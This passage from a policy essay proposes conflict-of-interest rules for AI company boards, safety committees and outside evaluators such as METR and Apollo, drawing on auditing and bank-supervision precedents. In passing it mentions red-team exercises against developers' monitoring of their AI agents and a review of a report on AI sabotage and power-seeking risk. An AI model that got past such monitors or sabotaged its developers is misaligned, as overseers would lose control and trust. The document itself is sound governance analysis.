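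None of this shows that a trustee did anyone a favour. Most of these ties were professional, and the shared house was six years in the past, longer than almost any look-back period that courts and funders use. Some such ties were also hard to avoid in such a small field. But a judge in New York who had once lived with a litigant would have had to consider how close the two still were. The public descriptions of the Trust gave no sign that anyone asked the trustees a similar question.

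The membership has since changed a great deal. Christiano left in 2024 for a post in the US government. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, it said that Robinson, by then the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Kanika Bahl, another founding trustee, had also left. In October 2026 the Trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Shah is still a trustee and chairs the Trust. The newer trustees built their careers largely outside the AI safety community, so they are less likely to be old friends of Anthropic's founders.

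Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". An economist and a former judge may find it easy to vote against the founders but hard to tell when a technical argument for releasing a model is weak. With this change, the Trust seems to have become more independent of the founders but less knowledgeable about the technology, a trade-off that grantmakers also face.

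### OpenAI's directors and an outside tie

OpenAI's best-known conflict rules concern financial interests. When it created a profit-making arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of its nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in that arm. Directors with stakes could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. In March 2024, after an outside law firm reviewed the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the policy would apply to friends, partners or relatives.

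Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had a tie that a purely financial rule would miss. She joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2020, while she was also an executive at Neuralink, a company owned by Elon Musk. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. The public learned in July 2022, from a Business Insider article based on Texas court records, that Zilis and Musk had had twins in November 2021. The article does not establish when her fellow directors found out. Zilis stayed on the board until 2023.

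The usual tests of independence would have been little help here, even if OpenAI had been a listed company, because they concern a director's ties to the company or its management. By 2022 Musk was a former donor to OpenAI, not an executive or director, and had AI interests of his own at Tesla. In 2023 he launched a direct competitor, xAI. A director can be independent of the chief executive and still have a personal tie to someone who would gain from the board's confidential papers or decisions.

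AI company boards should ask directors about personal ties to people at rival developers, major investors and large donors, as well as to the company's own executives. Recusal would often be enough. A director whose partner works at a rival could skip discussions of plans to compete with it, and not receive the related papers, but take part in everything else. If the rival's business overlaps with nearly everything the board discusses, the director would miss so much that resigning makes more sense.

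### A stricter test for safety committees

AI companies can use much of ordinary board practice largely unchanged. They can send directors a yearly questionnaire, have the whole board decide whether each director is independent, and treat anyone in a director's household as family. A private company can do all of this before any exchange requires it. The questionnaire needs specific questions about friendship. Directors should also report a new tie within days, since one that begins in February could otherwise go unreported until the following January.

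*Marchand* concerned safety oversight as well as friendship. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it, and the court allowed a claim that the directors had failed even to try to monitor the company's most important risk. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if its models caused serious harm. A safety committee would do little to prevent such harm if its members were unwilling to delay a friend's product.

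The committee's members also have to be independent of more people than ordinary directors do. An ordinary director mainly judges the chief executive and a few senior officers. A safety committee also depends on the staff who test a model, write the risk report and recommend a release, few of whom are executive officers. A director whose brother leads the company's model testing may pass the NYSE's fixed independence tests if the brother isn't an executive officer, but that tie should disqualify the director from a safety committee.

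Delaware already has a tougher standard that such committees could borrow. When a board appoints a special committee to decide whether the company should pursue a lawsuit against its own directors, the committee has to prove its independence. In the *Oracle* case of 2003, a committee of two Stanford professors failed to do so because the directors under investigation included a fellow Stanford professor and people with donor ties to the university. The committee carried the burden of proof, so the judge's doubts about its independence were enough to decide the question, even though nobody had shown that the professors were biased.

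It makes sense to hold a safety committee's members responsible for reporting their ties, since only they know who their friends are. Each could sign a statement that they have no romantic, family or household tie, and no close friendship, with anyone who builds, tests or approves the company's models. The statement could cover the past three years, the period the NYSE already uses for former jobs. Three years is arbitrary for friendships and romances, but directors already know how to apply it. Letting members disclose a tie and stay on the committee would be a poor substitute, because directors in one experiment favoured the chief executive more when they had disclosed a friendship with that person.

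Strict recusal rules work only if the committee has enough members. In October 2026 Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If one had to step aside, the other would decide alone. If each had an independent 10% chance of a conflict on a given matter, about one matter in five would leave the committee with one member or none. With five members and the same chance, fewer than one matter in 100 would leave it with under three. Assuming independence is optimistic in a small field, where ties tend to cluster, but directors from outside the field should have fewer ties.

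Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it. This gives the chair less reason to worry about the company's profits. It also makes the chair less likely to become friends with executives through making decisions together, but it doesn't address existing friendships.

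The strongest objection to a stricter test is that it would exclude the people who understand AI safety best. This is less of a problem for a board than for a small grant fund, because a large AI company needs only a handful of directors and can afford to search widely and pay well. It can also hire an expert with disqualifying ties to answer the committee's questions in writing, without giving them a vote.

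Someone has to check the members' statements, and it should not be company lawyers who report to the chief executive. At Anthropic, the Trust could do it with help from outside lawyers, since it already elects most of the directors. The trustees should answer the same questions and send their answers to someone outside both the Trust and the company, because a trustee's friendship with a founder could affect the choice of every director the Trust elects.

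## Organisations that evaluate AI systems

A board deciding whether to release a model relies on tests done by other people, some of whom work for outside evaluators. These organisations test AI systems or check developers' safety claims, and report the results to others. The closest established equivalent is financial auditing, in which an outside accounting firm examines a company's books and investors who never see the books rely on the firm's opinion.

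### Ties that cost an auditor its independence

Under the SEC's *§ 210.2–01* (2021), an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor can't judge the client objectively and impartially. The rule then lists situations that fail this test. For relatives, it uses two groups:

- Immediate family means a spouse, a "spousal equivalent" and dependants. The SEC treats their investments much like the auditor's own, so an auditor whose husband holds shares in the client isn't independent.
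- Close family adds parents, siblings and children who are no longer dependants. Their jobs matter too, but only jobs with influence over the client's accounting records or financial statements.

An auditor is disqualified if their sister is the client's financial controller, but not if she drives a delivery van for the client.

The SEC doesn't define a spousal equivalent. A couple who have shared a home for ten years presumably qualify, but it is unclear whether a couple who live in separate flats do. Neither of the SEC's family categories includes housemates or friends, so only the general test can cover them.

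Besides the people who check the accounts, these rules cover specialists whom the audit team consults, everyone above the team up to the firm's chief executive, and whoever recommends the lead partner's pay. They also cover the other partners in the lead partner's office, and any partner or manager who has done at least ten hours of other work for the client. A rule this broad would have covered the person with the ties in Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, who ran Open Philanthropy.

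If one person at an audit firm has a tie to a client, the whole firm can lose its independence from that client. The firm therefore has a strong reason to look for ties before the work starts, when it can easily move an auditor to another client. Moving the auditor is useless once the firm has signed its opinion.

The SEC also requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit's quality to leave a client's audit after five years in a row and stay away for five. A member of the audit team who takes a senior financial job at the client must generally have been off the team for a year first, or the audit firm loses its independence.

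### A friendship and a romance at Ernst & Young

In September 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that auditors' close personal relationships had broken independence rules on two audits. These were the SEC's first enforcement actions over such relationships, according to its *Ernst & Young, Former Partners Charged With Violating Auditor Independence Rules* (2016). Neither the firm nor the individuals charged admitted or denied the findings.

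In 2010 a client told Ernst & Young that it was thinking of changing auditors, and the firm brought in a new lead partner whose job included mending the relationship. *Implications for Issuers from Recent Auditor Independence Enforcement Cases*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, describes the friendship that developed between the partner and the client's finance chief. Over three years they went on seven out-of-town trips with members of their families, stayed at each other's homes, and went to many football and hockey games. The expenses came to more than $100,000, and most of the entertainment was billed to the client as audit costs. Items listed as "entertainment" in Ernst & Young's own spreadsheets were listed as "meals" in the version for the client.

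A partner on another audit team and the client's chief accounting officer had a romantic relationship, which they kept secret from their employers for about two years. During that time, the officer signed letters stating that he knew of nothing that would compromise the auditor's independence.

Colleagues noticed signs of both relationships. In 2012 two senior partners saw that the lead partner on the first audit had twice the expenses of the next highest spender, but they didn't investigate. On the other audit, staff in the client's accounting and treasury departments told the supervising partner that they suspected an affair. He made no inquiries and approved the release of the audit report. The relationship came to light only when one of the client's employees made an internal whistleblower complaint in June 2014.

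Ernst & Young had asked its auditors about family, employment and financial ties to clients, but had not specifically asked about other close relationships. An auditor dating a client's executive could have answered every question truthfully without disclosing the relationship. Two people already hiding a romance might not have answered a direct question honestly, but the question would have made it clear to the supervising partner that he needed to report the rumour he had heard.

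The firm has since required audit teams to ask the client's management whether they know of any "close relationships" between the auditors and people at the client. This is probably the better reform, because audit teams now ask people other than the couple, and in this case several such people already had suspicions.

The SEC also suspended the supervising partner from practising before it as an accountant, with the right to apply for reinstatement after three years. He had no improper relationship himself, but he had failed to ask about someone else's. Ernst & Young withdrew two years of audit reports, and the client had to pay another firm to audit those years again.

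The five-year limit on lead partners would not have prevented any of this, because the friendship formed within about three years and the romance within less. Rotation may stop people from becoming too close over a long association, but it does little when they get on well from the start.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank supervisors spend far more time with the people they judge than auditors do. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have long stationed examiners at the largest US banks for most of the year. These examiners see the same managers every week, and friendships can form through work alone.

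The OCC generally moves the lead examiner at a large bank after five years. A 2004 federal law also bars senior examiners from taking paid work at a bank for a year after they leave government if they had broad responsibility for that bank during at least two of their last 12 months in government. Breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry of up to five years. Congress passed the law after the OCC's lead examiner for Riggs Bank, which was in serious trouble over its money laundering controls, retired and went to work there.

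Some evidence suggests that a change of supervisor matters. In many US states, state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. It attributed this mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy, and found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The study is good evidence for having a second agency examine the same bank, but much weaker evidence that moving one examiner after five years prevents favouritism, because the agencies differed in other ways too.

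A five-year rotation period may also be far too long. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for a confidential report on its supervision before the financial crisis. One of them said they had seen "capture", meaning deference to the bank being supervised, set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is one person's impression and describes a workplace culture more than a friendship, but no rotation period could be short enough to prevent capture that sets in so quickly.

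### The same arrangement in AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan and cited bank supervision as a precedent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation and reports that Anthropic has begun working with them.

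He named METR as an example of an evaluator. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it has already made short visits of this kind. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI in October. One of the two testers came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

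Personal ties probably do limited harm when a tester is trying to get attacks past a monitoring system, because each attack either works or doesn't, and a friend at the company can't do much to change that. The danger is greater when an evaluator has to weigh an argument, which evaluators with ongoing access would often have to do.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how much judgement evaluation involves. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed overall but disputed parts of the reasoning, and graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. It also sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. After private replies, METR dropped some objections and downgraded others. It downgraded one, about whether Anthropic's training environments rewarded the model for seeking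 power, from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more results.

A good answer should change a reviewer's mind, and METR marked where answers did so. But readers can't see those answers, so they have to trust that the reviewer would have found them equally convincing from a stranger.

METR has been unusually open about a related pressure, its need to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. In early 2026 it examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. Any of the four could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that working relationships influenced both this option and the organisation's decision to contest relatively few redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly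 defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

Recusal can't solve this problem, because every tester at METR depends on the same companies for access. A legal right of access would help, and so would having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) would require developers to engage external evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, at least one would need to have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient. These requirements are sensible, but an evaluator with no financial ties could still send a tester who shares a house with the head of the team under review.

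### What AI evaluators' rules cover

METR has not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations, as its founder, Beth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. Barnes also sold her shares in OpenAI, her former employer, to reduce any real or perceived conflict of interest. METR can't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies either, though it uses free access to the companies' models.

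Under its more general rule for other conflicts, METR commits to mitigating them where possible and to disclosing in its reports any that it could not mitigate. This wording is broad enough to include a marriage or a friendship, and METR publishes a full policy alongside it. Disclosure in the report itself is especially valuable because that is where someone relying on the findings will look.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, asks for a fair market price for its work but refuses any fee that depends on the result. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also commits Apollo to recusing anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. The norms don't mention partners, housemates or friends, and they don't provide for public declarations. Apollo describes them as only some details of an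 internal policy, so the rest of that policy may well cover personal ties.

General ethics rules apply to government evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so its employees follow the same federal ethics rule as financial regulators' staff. The rule covers housemates but doesn't name friends. Most financial reports filed by the center's employees are confidential.

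The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, and its civil servants follow the Civil Service Code. The code forbids them to use their position to further their own private interests or anyone else's. That would cover doing a favour for a partner or friend, although the code does not mention either relationship. The code itself does not require public declarations.

The European Union requires the most public disclosure. Its AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the European Commission on general-purpose models and can warn it about dangerous ones. Under Article 68, the experts must be independent of AI providers, and each must draw up a declaration of interests for publication. The article doesn't specify which interests they must declare. For a personal tie, stating the category would be enough, such as "a close personal tie to an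 employee of this developer".

Evaluators have also begun to write shared standards. METR's *Careers* page mentions its contribution to AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum. A shared standard is a good place for questions about close ties, because a developer could then expect the same questions from every evaluator, and no evaluator would seem intrusive for asking them.

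Apart Research (2025), which runs AI safety research programmes, requires managers to disclose a romantic or sexual relationship within their reporting line within 48 hours of its start. Other employees must disclose any such relationship that creates an actual or perceived conflict. The policy is about the workplace, but an evaluator could easily extend its deadline to relationships with people at the companies it tests.

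### Which testers should step aside

The main difficulty is the shortage of testers. A large accounting firm can usually find another partner to replace one who is recused, but METR's website lists 27 technical staff. Barnes points out that METR needs people who follow the latest safety research closely and might otherwise work at AI companies. Such people are bound to have friends at those companies.

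The SEC's distinction between a controller and a van driver is therefore worth copying. Suppose half of those 27 people have a close friend in a company with thousands of employees, but only one in ten has a close tie to someone who works on the model under test. A rule covering ties to anyone at the company would leave 13 or 14 people free to do the evaluation, while a rule covering only ties to people who work on the model would leave about 24. The gap matters more for specialised work. If only four people can run a particular test, the broader rule would leave none of them available about 6% of the time, while the narrower one would almost never do so. These figures are invented, and real ties cluster, but the narrower rule would exclude far fewer people under any plausible numbers.

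An evaluator could staff each engagement on roughly these lines:

| The tester's tie | The other person builds, tests or approves the model | The other person works elsewhere at the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | Off the engagement | Off the engagement, since AI companies often pay staff partly in shares |
| Parent, sibling or adult child | Off the engagement | Reports the tie |
| Housemate | Off the engagement | Reports the tie |
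| Partner until less than three years ago | Off the engagement | Reports the tie |
| Close friend | Off the engagement, unless nobody else can do the work | Reports the tie |
| Former colleague or acquaintance | Reports the tie if the two still meet socially | No action |

"Builds, tests or approves" should include the people who write the developer's risk report, because evaluators often spend more time arguing with them than with the engineers. If a tester discloses a personal relationship but does not step aside, someone outside the engagement can decide whether it matters, weighing much the same factors as a federal ethics official would.

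The rule should also cover anyone who can change the evaluator's conclusions or who sets the testers' pay. In a small organisation that usually includes its head, who is quite likely to know the heads of AI companies socially. If the head is recused, another senior person could sign the report, and an outside director could check that the head stayed out of it.

METR and Apollo Research should be able to keep a staff member with a conflict of interest away from an engagement with little extra work, because both already restrict access to sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which is siloed even inside the organisation. Apollo Research limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical.

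### Questions, rotation and a statement in the report

Before choosing a team, the evaluator should ask its staff directly whether in the past three years they have lived with, dated or gone on holiday with anyone who works on the model. It should put the same question to the developer, as Ernst & Young's auditors now do with their clients' managers. Staff on both sides also need someone they can report suspected undisclosed relationships to, and that person must be required to investigate.

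A five-year limit would have almost no effect on embedded evaluators. METR became a standalone organisation only at the end of 2023, so no one has yet worked there under its present name for that long. A limit of 12 to 18 months at one developer seems more reasonable, with a month's overlap between the old and new evaluators. There is no good evidence for that exact figure, which is a compromise between the time someone needs to learn how a company works and the time in which colleagues become friends.

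An evaluator that works with several developers could rotate its embedded staff by swapping them between companies, without hiring more people. But a tester who moves straight from Anthropic to OpenAI takes one company's secrets to its rival, and either company could reasonably object. Having testers work on public models for a few months between placements would help, though it would leave METR or Apollo with fewer people for embedded work.

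A cooling-off period before joining the developer is harder to justify if it applies to all staff. AI companies are the obvious next employers for many testers, and a one-year ban could deter the recruits whom evaluators already struggle to hire. It would be better to apply the ban only to senior staff, as in banking, meaning those who led an evaluation or worked inside the company for several months. Anyone else who starts discussing a job with a developer should report it at once and stop working on that developer's models.

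Every evaluation report should also contain a short statement on conflicts of interest, even when there are none. If an evaluator mentions only the conflicts it failed to mitigate, a reader who sees none listed can't tell whether nobody had a tie, whether the evaluator kept the people who did off the review, or whether it never asked. Two sentences would be enough: "We asked everyone who worked on this review about financial and close personal ties to the developer. One person had such a tie and took no part."

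If the only person who can run a test is a close friend of someone on the model's team, the evaluator can pair that person with a tester from another organisation, much as METR and Redwood Research worked together at OpenAI. The second tester should have access to the raw results and the right to publish a disagreement. The evaluator should then disclose in its statement that a close personal tie remained and say who checked the work.
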